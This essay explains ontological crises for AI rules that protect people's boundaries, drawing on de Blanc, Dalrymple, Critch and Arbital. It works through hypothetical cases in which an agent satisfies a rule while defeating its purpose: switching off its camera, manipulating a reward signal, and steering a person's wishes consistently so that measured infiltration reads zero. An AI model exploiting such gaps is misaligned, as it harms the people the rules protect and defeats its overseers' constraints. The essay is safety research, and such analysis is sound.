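# Ontological crises for constraints that protect persons' boundaries

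## The problem in outline

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal or constraint has no clear meaning in its new model of the world. The name comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a paper about artificial agents that discover the world does not consist of the things their programmers described. People can go through something similar. The entry *Ontological crisis* on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature first appeared, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild motives that only made sense under the old view.

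To protect people, a rule might forbid an AI to cross a person's boundary, the part of a living system that separates its inside from its surroundings and carries influence in and out. Such a rule depends on a model of the world that includes persons and boundaries. If the AI later adopts a model that includes neither, it is no longer clear what the rule forbids.

### World models and ontologies

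An agent uses a world model to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. The term is used loosely, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so helps the agent understand, predict or decide. In the usual mathematical version, one part of the model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action, and another part gives the probability of each observation, given the state. The agent sees only the observations and must infer the state from them. No world model covers everything. A model of the atmosphere for weather forecasting, for example, includes only what matters to the forecast.

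The ontology of a world model is the set of kinds of state and object it uses. De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" almost interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because an agent can improve its predictions without changing its ontology. For example, a robot changes a probability when it learns that a door sticks, but changes its ontology when it learns that what it took for one door is really two.

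De Blanc argues that an agent would not be very powerful if programmers froze its ontology to avoid trouble. A theorem in Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*, supports part of this argument. The theorem covers any agent that accepts goals with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence and succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can estimate the probability *P* of any transition in the agent's environment by giving it either-or goals and noting which branch it pursues. The error is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0, this is 0.1 when *n* is 51 and 0.01 when *n* is 5,001. So an agent that does well at long tasks contains an accurate world model, whether or not anyone built one in. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment;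 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

The theorem assumes a fixed set of states, so on its own it shows only pressure towards accuracy. Pressure towards a new ontology arises when the old states cannot fit the evidence however the agent adjusts its probabilities. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a working agent that routinely meets this situation. The agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games from the pixels on the screen, and it writes its own inventory of object types and a program that predicts how each action affects them. It assumes that the games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object in the same context has different effects at different times, the inventory probably lacks a distinction. The agent then looks for a distinction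 that separates the cases and rewrites its program around it.

In de Blanc's own example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature, which its programmers have defined by the motion of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics. This change goes further than adding a distinction, because atoms are no longer sharply defined objects and the new ontology may not refer to them at all. Since the goal was defined in terms of atoms, the agent can no longer tell a good state from a bad one, although the region is as warm as before.

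One way round this is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, maximises the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because the builders care about the environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. If a rule meant to protect a person only forbids the agent to *observe* itself injuring someone, the agent can comply by switching off its camera.

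### Goals and prohibitions

De Blanc's agents each have a utility function that gives every state a number, and they try to bring about states with high numbers. A prohibition only sorts courses of action into permitted and forbidden, and gives the agent no reason to prefer one permitted course to another. An agent can have both a goal and a prohibition that rules out some ways of pursuing it.

David Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) explains why a designer might rely on the prohibition. Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, led Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and is now a technical advisor to it, according to ARIA. He proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe instead of what is valuable, with perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. The measure of success should have a ceiling and a floor, or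 be a yes or no. It should apply to the whole course of events, including the AI's actions, because a measure of the final state alone would permit any means of reaching it. It should also give no extra reward for raising the probability of success above some level, such as 98%, since an agent in an uncertain world can nearly always make success slightly more likely by gaining more power.

Dalrymple says that the absence of a catastrophe is also hard to specify, mostly because it is difficult to link high-level human concepts to the physical mechanisms an AI can act on. A change of ontology disturbs those links. If an agent's goal loses its meaning as a result, somebody will probably notice, because the agent has nothing left to aim at, but an agent whose prohibition has lost its meaning can carry on with its work.

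### Why boundaries

In the published Q&A *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He mainly means the boundaries of humans, and to some degree those of animals, plants and institutions. He hopes that rules about these boundaries can provide safety without anyone first having to load all of ethics into a machine.

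He calls the underlying conjecture the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" means concerning what one may and may not do. The hypothesis is that possible futures have some set of features, describable in terms people can understand, and that humanity would very likely avoid an existential catastrophe if all of these features were kept near zero. The hypothesis also includes the claim that keeping them there is feasible, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

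*Safety First*, a post that collects Dalrymple's statements of the idea, includes the comparison that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. It also shows the limits of such simple rules. A rule against crossing boundaries would work against violence and pandemics, but it would probably bar the AI from curing cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's boundary, and clean air and clean water would need separate clauses. According to a summary of the plan in the same post, such rules would guarantee safety for a few weeks until something better is available, but relying on them for decades could be risky. The length of time also matters because a rule that has to last longer will probably have to survive more changes of model.

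Boundaries are a natural candidate for the features because they exist at many scales. Andrew Critch, whose mathematical definition Dalrymple relies on, lists cell membranes, skin, garden fences, digital firewalls and national borders. In passages gathered in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and Dalrymple says he wants to check an AI's behaviour against them "relative to alien and shifting predictive ontologies". Part of their appeal, then, is that they might survive an ontological crisis better than most human concepts.

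The hypothesis faces serious objections. A reader of the compilation argued that no finite list of prohibitions can secure humanity's survival. In the reader's example, an AI automates the entire economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, and the AI has arguably crossed nobody's boundary. The compiler replied that an AI that had promised its support would be stealing if it withdrew that support, but this reply helps only if the AI made such a promise. A commenter on Dalrymple's list raised the problem of persuasion so effective that it leaves people insane, and doubted that anyone could tell it from honest argument without already knowing what humans value. Dalrymple answered that the AI in his proposal would submit only proofs that a plan meets its specification, and that its model of the world would stay largely agnostic about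 human behaviour. He granted that someone could deliberately remove the second safeguard.

Dalrymple himself raises the simpler difficulty of surgery. A patient may consent to being cut, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. The constraint should therefore forbid only crossings that the person has not decided to allow, and any translation of it has to preserve the person's power to decide as well as the location of the skin. Dalrymple thought Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" might handle consent, but said he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

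In 2025 his programme turned towards general tools for mathematical assurance, a shift he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, that his earlier plan was technically feasible but no longer politically feasible, because it needed every major developer to adopt a safe method. He also now thinks, as he puts it in *Dialogue*, that leading language models have grasped a natural concept of good, which would make a separate rule about boundaries less necessary.

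In the interview, Dalrymple expects any new physics to be "pretty far out", since physicists have already explored scales of energy and length many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects critical infrastructure. He may well be right, and if so, an ontological crisis about atoms, like de Blanc's example, is unlikely to cause trouble for rules about people. But an AI can keep the same physics and still change how it defines the larger objects it uses to predict the world, including persons.

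### Ada's corridor

A small example, adapted from de Blanc, shows the difficulty. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor detects only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between.

The cells are numbered 1 to 4 from the left, and a person called Ada is in cell 3. The robot starts at the left end and runs errands. Its programmers have given it one prohibition, which is not to enter cell 3. The sensor does not detect Ada, so the robot's only information about where she is lies in that rule.

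Suppose that one afternoon, while Ada is out and the programmers have lifted the rule, the robot finds that it takes four moves to get from one end of the corridor to the other. Its model predicted three. The corridor must have five cells, which we can call A, B, C, D and E. Ada then comes back to the spot where she always sits, and the programmers restore the rule. Which cell may the robot not enter?

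Ada's cell was third from the left, which is now C, but also second from the right, which is now D. Alternatively, the corridor's length may be unchanged and the cells shorter than the robot believed. The old cell 3 would then run from 50% to 75% of the way along the corridor, overlapping both C, which ends at 60%, and D, which begins there. The cautious answer would be to close both cells, though this would also close some floor that was never Ada's.

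In de Blanc's version, the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, which is easy to identify intuitively because it still looks like the right end. Here, the robot cannot find Ada's cell by looking, because B, C and D all produce the same sensor reading. De Blanc proposes comparing how the two models behave to build a map, possibly probabilistic, from each new state to old ones.

### Measures of information

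Comparing models in this way takes a little mathematics, starting with probability distributions. A **probability distribution** gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For a fair coin, heads and tails each have a probability of one half.

**Entropy** measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution, usually in bits. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

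**Mutual information** is how much learning one thing reduces the entropy of another, on average. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and tells you the result. A report that is always right carries 1 bit of information about the coin. One that is wrong one time in ten carries about 0.53 bits, and one about a different coin carries none.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** measures how badly one distribution, *Q*, approximates the true one, *P*. The formula is *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*Q*), and the result is zero only when the two are identical. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the model gives heads a probability of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Reversing the distributions, so that the coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.9, raises the divergence to about 0.74 bits. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the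 divergence is infinite.

### The order of the work

To carry Ada's protection from the old model to the new one, we must first define her boundary and what counts as crossing it, because "do not enter cell 3" is only a stand-in for these. We must then understand how the rule fails when its terms stop referring to anything, and translate it using one of several rival methods. Even a good translation can leave cases unsettled that the old rule never had to decide, such as a cell that is only partly Ada's. Finally, we must check that the robot's new rule still protects Ada.

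## Defining a boundary crossing, and how better prediction hides it

In the LessWrong post *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch uses probability and cause and effect to define a boundary and what counts as crossing it. The post measures in bits the influence that gets past a boundary. However, an AI has to calculate this number from its own world model, and the number can shrink as the model improves, even if the same thing is happening to Ada.

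### Four parts of the world

Critch starts with the state of the entire world at each moment, in full detail. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one, which makes the world what mathematicians call a Markov chain. He then divides the state into four parts:

- the environment, *E*, which is everything outside the living system;
- the passive boundary, *P*, which consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on Ada's eyes;
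- the active boundary, *A*, which consists of the features that the inside mainly controls, such as the movements of her hands;
- the inside, *V* (for "viscera"), which includes her organs and her thoughts.

Together the parts must account for everything in the world exactly once, though they need not be separate regions of space.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment can affect Ada's inside and her actions only through her perceptions, and her inside can affect the environment and her perceptions only through her actions. Critch defines a living system as a part of the world that has roughly this structure and makes decisions that maintain it.

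In the comments, Scott Garrabrant, who had earlier developed Cartesian frames, a mathematical account of how agents and environments fit together, called the strict division into *P* and *A* unrealistic. He said that both sides, or neither, may seem to control some features of a boundary. Critch suggested assigning each fine-grained feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant found that too approximate.

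Garrabrant also objected to how the definition handles time. It relies on a single clock for the whole world, and Critch says he has left out relativity and quantum mechanics, though he doubts that this makes the concept useless. Dalrymple calls the clock "clearly inadequate" in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, and would rather record only which events causally precede which others. An AI whose new physics has no universal "next moment" could not apply the definition as Critch wrote it.

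### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries leak. Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information, written I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), which is the mutual information between *X* and *Y* for someone who already knows *Z*. Influence that leaks inwards is infiltration:

Infil = Aggₜ I((*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁); *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Infiltration is how much learning the state of the environment would improve an observer's prediction of Ada's thoughts and actions at the next moment. The observer already knows everything about Ada at time *t*, including her thoughts, her actions and what is reaching her senses. If the environment affects her only through her senses, learning its state doesn't improve the prediction, and the infiltration is 0. "Agg" stands for any way of combining the values for different moments, such as the average or the maximum.

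Influence that leaks outwards is exfiltration:

Exfil = Aggₜ I((*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁); *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

Here the observer knows the environment and Ada's boundary, and the question is how much better they could predict what happens around her if they also knew her inside.

Chris Lakin's plain-language account, *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, gives everyday examples of infiltration and exfiltration. A light shone at you reaches your brain through your eyes, so it isn't infiltration, but a virus in the air may affect you in ways you cannot control. Your brain waves spreading into the fields around you are an example of exfiltration. Lakin treats exfiltration as a loss of privacy, since people want to affect the world through what they choose to say and do, not by having their minds read.

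Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside statistically independent once you know its values. Critch's is "directed" because it has separate channels for inward and outward influence. In the discussion under *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, agent foundations researcher Abram Demski doubts that the name fits, because a Markov blanket in the strict sense is exact.

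Infiltration does not cover harm that arrives by the normal route. If someone ruins Ada's life with a lie, the lie enters through her ears and adds nothing to the infiltration total. A commenter on Lakin's post argued that knowing an attacker can get in only by the front door does not help much. Even a perfect measure of infiltration would therefore support only part of the protection Dalrymple wants.

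### Crossings and violations

Critch uses a **decision rule** to describe how a living system behaves. The rule takes the system's current inside, actions and perceptions (*V*, *A*, *P*) and gives probabilities for its next inside and actions. It describes what the system does, not how well it chooses. Since the rule leaves out the environment, it can be exactly right only when infiltration is 0.

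One of Critch's suggestions is to measure the rule's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the rule's. The smallest average error any rule can achieve at a given moment then equals the infiltration at that moment, so infiltration is the part of Ada's behaviour that no decision rule of her own can explain.

Critch uses the rule to separate crossings from violations. In his example, two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. The DNA crosses Bailey's boundary. But if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane, the crossing follows the rule and does not violate the boundary.

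The formula for infiltration does not distinguish DNA that Bailey has let in from DNA that Alex has forced in, since both raise the total by the same amount. To tell them apart, one has to know what Bailey's decision rule was before the membrane opened and whether that rule led to the opening. Lakin's account omits this step and defines a violation as infiltration, which would make every surgical operation a violation.

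### How objective the definition is

Critch claims that boundaries have a relatively objective meaning. He defines them using Claude Shannon's mutual information and Judea Pearl's theory of causation, neither of which depends on what anyone wants, so observers with very different preferences could agree on whether something has crossed a boundary. He also speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, and thinks there is a theorem to be found. If he is right, the definition seems well suited to an ontological crisis, because almost any new model will still include probabilities and causes.

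Two observers who apply the formula to the same inputs will get the same number. But they must first agree on how to divide the world into four parts and on a probability distribution, which Critch calls φ, over the world's possible histories.

Several writers doubt that there is a single correct way to draw the division. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and borrows Niels Bohr's example of a person feeling the way with a stick, which might or might not count as part of the person. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Its procedure for identifying decisions by experiment has a similar problem, because if a model leaves out a real decision, the procedure labels the effects of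 that decision as decisions instead. If the AI's model had no variable for Ada's choice of a drink, the procedure might identify her hand as making the choice.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) describes a related confusion in the literature on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living systems. The theory's division between organism and environment closely resembles Critch's. Markov blankets began as a tool for making inferences with a model, but Friston's followers came to treat them as physical boundaries in the world. The paper argues that this requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

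These doubts may not matter much for a human body. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and any sensible division will put Ada's brain inside and the corridor outside. The choice of φ is a bigger problem.

### A leak in Ada's boundary

Suppose someone has hidden a device under Ada's chair that acts on her brain without her noticing. It has two settings, tea and coffee. Half the time, the device makes Ada's next wish for a drink match the setting. The other half, she is equally likely to want either drink, whatever the setting. Her wish therefore matches the setting 75% of the time.

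The setting is part of *E*, and her wish is part of *V*. This example assumes that the setting is as unpredictable as a fair coin, even to someone who knows Ada's present state. For an observer who does not know the setting, she is equally likely to want either drink, so her wish has an entropy of 1 bit. For an observer who knows the setting, the probabilities are 75% and 25%, and the entropy is 0.811 bits. The infiltration is the difference, 0.189 bits.

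We get the same figure from the decision rule. The best rule that ignores the device gives tea and coffee a probability of 50% each, and the divergence of the true probabilities, 75% and 25%, from those is 0.189 bits.

Suppose the robot from the corridor controls the device. At first, its world model treats the setting as a coin toss. Later it adopts a better model, which includes the robot's plans and predicts with 99% confidence that the setting will be tea. The device works exactly as before, but the measured infiltration falls to about 0.008 bits.

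This happens because infiltration can never exceed the entropy of *E* given *V*, *A* and *P*, which is the uncertainty that remains about *E* once those three are known. That uncertainty shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the environment.

| Probability that the model gives to "tea" | Entropy of the setting (bits) | Measured infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.070 |
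| 99% | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

An AI can end up in the bottom row without being especially good at prediction. Many planning programs evaluate a plan by assuming that they will carry it out. On that assumption, the plan "keep the device on tea" leaves no uncertainty about the setting, so its infiltration is 0. The plan "toss a coin each time to choose the setting" has an infiltration of 0.189 bits. A rule that limited infiltration to 0.1 bits would therefore forbid the robot to manipulate Ada at random but allow it to manipulate her consistently.

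The test for violations fails in the same way. When the device is set to tea 99% of the time, the decision rule that best describes Ada gives tea a probability of 74.5%, almost exactly the true figure of 75% when the device is on tea. The rule therefore includes the device's influence as if it were Ada's own taste for tea. If the robot then compares her wish with her decision rule, the two will match and it will detect no violation.

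### When everything is predictable

Demski makes the general point in a footnote to *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*. In a model with complete information about the world, every variable is independent of every other, because one known fact cannot change your mind about another. Any set of variables is then a Markov blanket. Ada's skin would still qualify as a boundary, but so would a line drawn through the middle of her chest. (Demski later accepted that the post's main argument, which is about agents that move, rested on an unnecessary assumption. The footnote does not depend on it.)

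The same thing can happen to privacy. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin remarks that if you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would not be sovereign from your perspective, and the idea of a boundary would no longer make sense. Critch's formula gives the same result because the scan is part of the environment. An observer who knows the environment already knows Ada's inside and learns nothing more by looking there. Exfiltration is therefore 0 as long as the simulation continues to match her, even though she has no privacy left.

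In the same exchange, Dalrymple imagines an AI that models people's internals so well that it naturally sees them as non-player characters, the figures a video game's program controls. Such an AI could predict Ada's wishes as easily as the device's setting, and would hardly need the idea that she decides anything to do so.

Critch's states describe the world itself, not anyone's model of it, so one could defend his definition by taking φ to be the true distribution, which doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. But the robot has no access to the true distribution and must use its best estimate. It is also not obvious that there is a true distribution that would help. Critch builds φ from a starting distribution, which someone has to specify, and the laws that carry each state into the next. If those laws are deterministic and the starting distribution contains only the world's actual initial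 state, every later state is certain and every boundary has an infiltration of 0.

### Measuring by intervention

Dalcy, a LessWrong contributor, came to a similar worry by thinking about Lenia, a simulated world in which some patterns, called gliders, move around while holding themselves together. A glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive various disturbances, such as bullets. If φ includes only histories in which a lone glider drifts through empty space, many other ways of dividing up that world will also have low infiltration, largely by accident. Adding bullets and rival patterns to φ removes these accidental boundaries, but someone has to choose which dangers to include, and Dalcy thinks this choice is subjective.

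Dalcy proposes starting from the stable mechanisms that produce the histories, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and defining boundaries by interventions. An intervention sets one variable to see what happens to the others. Dalcy would use procedures like those of Kenton and colleagues for this, unless there turns out to be one correct φ on which everyone can agree.

Work on measuring causes supports the move. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) treats it as well established that measuring a causal effect requires disturbing the source. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) points out that if we measured causation only by what normally happens, a light switch's power over the bulb would depend on how often someone used it.

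In Ada's case, the robot would intervene inside its model, without touching the device. It would replace its prediction of the setting with a fair coin toss, whatever it expects or plans to do, and calculate how much her wish then depends on the setting. The result is 0.189 bits in every row of the table, including the last.

The robot still has to know what would happen at settings it never uses. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) assume this kind of knowledge and note that observation alone cannot provide it. A robot that has always kept the device on tea has no record of what the coffee setting does. It has to work out the answer from its understanding of the device and of Ada's brain, and if that understanding is wrong, the measured infiltration will be wrong too.

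Janzing and colleagues also show that conditional mutual information can miss an influence even when the source is random. Suppose that Ada can read the device's setting on a label, but the device still affects her wish exactly as before. An observer who knows what she perceives now knows the setting, so Critch's infiltration is 0. Janzing and colleagues would cut the connection between the device and her brain, send her brain random settings instead, and measure how much her behaviour changes. This gives 0.189 bits when a fair coin chooses the setting. However, they draw the random settings from the source's usual distribution, so their figure also falls to 0.008 bits when the setting is tea 99% of the time.

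So an intervention needs a distribution of its own, and *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* lists three candidates. The observed distribution brings back the problem with the light switch. A uniform distribution gives every possible state the same probability, which can lead to absurd results. For example, if your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England is as much to blame as your friend, since she could have watered it too. A local distribution covers only states close to the actual one, which avoids blaming the Queen but requires a measure of closeness.

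The fair coin in Ada's example was a uniform distribution over two settings, and a change of ontology can make the odds of tea and coffee unequal. Suppose the robot's new model distinguishes 99 versions of the tea setting, which differ slightly in voltage but affect Ada in the same way, and only one coffee setting. If the robot gives each of the 100 settings the same probability, tea comes up 99% of the time and the measured infiltration is 0.008 bits again. The measurement changed because the robot counted the device's states differently, not because it predicted the device any better.

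*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) still recommends the uniform distribution, and reports that its findings hold under other distributions. But those findings concern whether a large-scale description of a system has more causal power than a small-scale one. That comparison can have the same result under many distributions, while a constraint with a limit of 0.1 bits depends on the actual number of bits.

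One remedy for the miscounting is to use channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce. Janzing and colleagues describe capacity as potential influence and mutual information as a measure of factual influence. The capacity of Ada's device is 0.189 bits, however finely the robot divides the settings. But it would rise to about 0.56 bits if the new model recognised one more setting that always makes her want tea, even if nobody ever used that setting. Capacity measures how vulnerable Ada is, so the robot could not use it to tell whether it had done anything to her. A robot that had to keep capacity low might also have to remove every dangerous object from her room.

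All these measures are calculated from variables. Kenton and colleagues advise making it fully clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and they warn that the level of detail may affect whether their procedure finds an agent. A robot whose new model has no variable for Ada's wish cannot calculate how the device affects that wish.

### Treating people as players

Dalrymple suggests that the AI use boundaries to identify the humans in the world, then define a cooperative game in which they count as players by stipulation, however well the AI can predict them. He says he has not thought much about this direction.

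In a game, a player's move is open by definition. Even if the robot were nearly certain that Ada will ask for tea, it would still have to treat the choice between tea and coffee as hers. It could then describe the device as making half of her moves for her. Describing the situation as a game has an advantage over measures of infiltration, because the robot cannot remove Ada's status as a player by learning more about her.

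Yet the robot's world model still has to specify which moves Ada can make in the game and what she knows when she makes them. If the model omits "refuse a drink", the robot could respect every move it lists for her and still override her. The model also has to identify the players. Dalrymple would use boundaries to do this, but in a model that predicts everything, Critch's measure cannot distinguish Ada's boundary from a line drawn anywhere else. The stipulation therefore depends on some other way of finding her, such as interventions or a record of where her boundary was before the model predicted so well.

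## How a prohibition fails when its terms stop referring

A robot can check whether it has crossed Ada's boundary only if it can find her in its world model. The ontology identification problem is the problem of keeping a goal or rule attached to the same things in the world as the agent's representation of the world changes. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, explains this using an agent with a goal. Losing that attachment has almost the opposite effect on an agent with a prohibition.

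### The diamond maximiser

The only goal of Arbital's agent is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Human values are hard to define, but the amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent also has unlimited computing power and meets no other agents like itself. Any remaining difficulty therefore cannot come from a vague goal or limited computing power.

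Two difficulties remain. The first, which Arbital calls the problem of unknown substrate, is that nobody may know what diamonds ultimately consist of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something physicists have not found. The second, unknown representation, arises even if the programmers know exactly what a diamond is, because they may not know which part of the agent's model represents one.

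AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, is an extreme case of unknown representation. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could take its actions as input and give its observations and rewards as output. The programmers know what a program's output means, since it is a prediction of, say, the next image from a webcam, but they have no general way to tell what the steps in between mean. A program that predicts the webcam perfectly may contain a detailed model of every atom in the room, but in an unknown format.

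In one of Arbital's examples, the program that predicts AIXI's observations simulates a large universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and sets out to predict those observations. To count the diamonds in AIXI's surroundings, a goal function would have to find that civilisation inside the program and decode its reasoning, which would help only if the civilisation had already counted them. A robot built like AIXI could predict every image of Ada drinking her tea without its programmers being able to tell which part of the program corresponded to Ada.

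### An agent that allows only atoms

One remedy is to let the agent consider only hypotheses that its programmers can read. In an example on Arbital, programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build a version of AIXI called AIXI-atomic. All its hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom has a number for its type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected count. The agent also has a fixed rule for working out what its camera would show in each simulated universe.

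Eventually, the agent will see the results of experiments that depend on quantum physics. A chemist would decide that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. AIXI-atomic cannot do this, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows.

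AIXI-atomic then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do as a result. Diamonds in our world would not count toward its goal, because it believes they are part of the simulation.

Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses would not be enough to correct this. If the goal function finds no type-6 objects in a quantum universe, it scores every outcome there 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer one outcome to another in almost all the universes it considers likely, so it acts to improve outcomes in the few unlikely ones that contain classical carbon. Giving every outcome in a universe the same score affects the agent's choices in the same way as giving that universe zero probability. Arbital says that the agent cares only about *fundamental* carbon with or without the added hypotheses.

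The missing step is to link "carbon" to nuclei with six protons, so that the old goal applies to the new universe. Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem, and the entry doesn't give even a candidate formula for it.

An agent can be consistent without rebinding a term. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could consistently conclude either that warmth does not exist and stop valuing it, or that moving particles are what warmth has always been and value it as before. The article recommends the second response as the default, but its argument is meant for people who are undecided and still feel inclined to value warmth. It would have no effect on an agent that had already dropped the concept.

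Humans are partly protected from this failure because they cannot delete their own feelings and may later change their minds. A robot that removes "person" from its model has made no error by its own standards, and it may keep nothing that would lead it to restore the rule about Ada.

### Trouble without new physics

According to Arbital, an agent with limited computing power would probably model the world at several levels of detail rather than atom by atom. It would represent an aeroplane as having wings when thinking about flight, and as made of atoms only when thinking about chemistry. Such an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers anything new about what they consist of. The programmers would therefore face the ontology identification problem early, while the agent's physics was still the same as theirs.

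Suppose the robot in Ada's corridor has an object in its model called "Ada", with a position and a speed. It then finds that it can predict obstructions with less computation by using a chart of how often each cell is blocked at each hour of the day. The chart contains everything the robot needs for its errands, and the robot's model of physics has not changed. But the chart has no entry for Ada, only one for a cell that is usually blocked in the afternoon.

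A reader who commented on the Arbital entry thought the problem came largely from the choice of the diamond example. The reader argued that nobody would define "person" by hand inside an AI's model. The AI would learn from experience what the word means, and could use the same process to find people again after its model of physics changed. Its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust by themselves. According to the reader, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently given much the same response.

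The objection is good, and it applies more to systems that learn their concepts from human language than to AIXI. But it assumes that the rule is always applied using the current learned concept. If the programmers found the part of the model that represented Ada last year and wired the rule to it, the rule will stay attached to that part even when a different part comes to represent her. The reader also accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objected mainly to this way of describing it.

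### Kinds of shift

How hard it is to rebind a term depends on how the old and new models are related. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is a family of problems. Several of them concern granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes a thing.

In the easiest case, the new model is more detailed than the old one, and the two are connected by a **bridge law**, a statement that identifies something in the old model with something in the new one. The molecular theory of heat provides one for temperature. If the robot discovered that each of its four old cells consisted of exactly two smaller ones, the bridge law would turn "do not enter cell 3" into "do not enter cells 5 and 6".

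**Multiple realisability** makes this harder, because many arrangements in the new model correspond to a single thing in the old one. Pain is the usual example in philosophy, since a human and a chimpanzee can both be in pain although their brains differ. Several combinations of genes can also give a person blue eyes, and Pärnpuu warns that an agent that knows only one combination will not realise there are others to look for.

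Ada can consent by nodding, signing a form or holding out her arm, and in a model of her brain each of these would be a different pattern of activity. A robot with a list of the patterns it has seen so far might not recognise a new way of saying no. Her behaviour would give it some clues, but Pärnpuu points out that behaviour can be a misleading guide to someone's state of mind.

In the hardest case, **incommensurability**, nothing in the new model corresponds to the old term. Pärnpuu takes the idea from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Newton's and Einstein's theories both account for the motion of the planets but use concepts with no logical relation to each other. If so, more observations will not produce a translation, because both theories already fit the observations. The example is disputable because Einstein's equations give almost the same results as Newton's at low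 speeds, and engineers switch between the two without difficulty. In Ada's case, a better example might be a model that predicts her movements from her brain chemistry and contains nothing that corresponds to her deciding anything.

Pärnpuu also describes shifts in which the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. A medical AI might define humans as biological organisms with a certain kind of DNA and certain body parts. This definition works until patients arrive with artificial limbs and computer chips in their brains. An operation on one of them could then go badly wrong.

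These kinds of shift can occur together, and Pärnpuu does not claim that the lines between them are sharp. A constraint about boundaries is especially likely to be affected by several at once, because it refers both to a person's body and to their decisions. If the robot had a good bridge law for Ada's skin but none for her consent, it could detect exactly when a surgeon's knife entered her body but could not determine whether she had agreed to the operation.

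### The same failure in a prohibition

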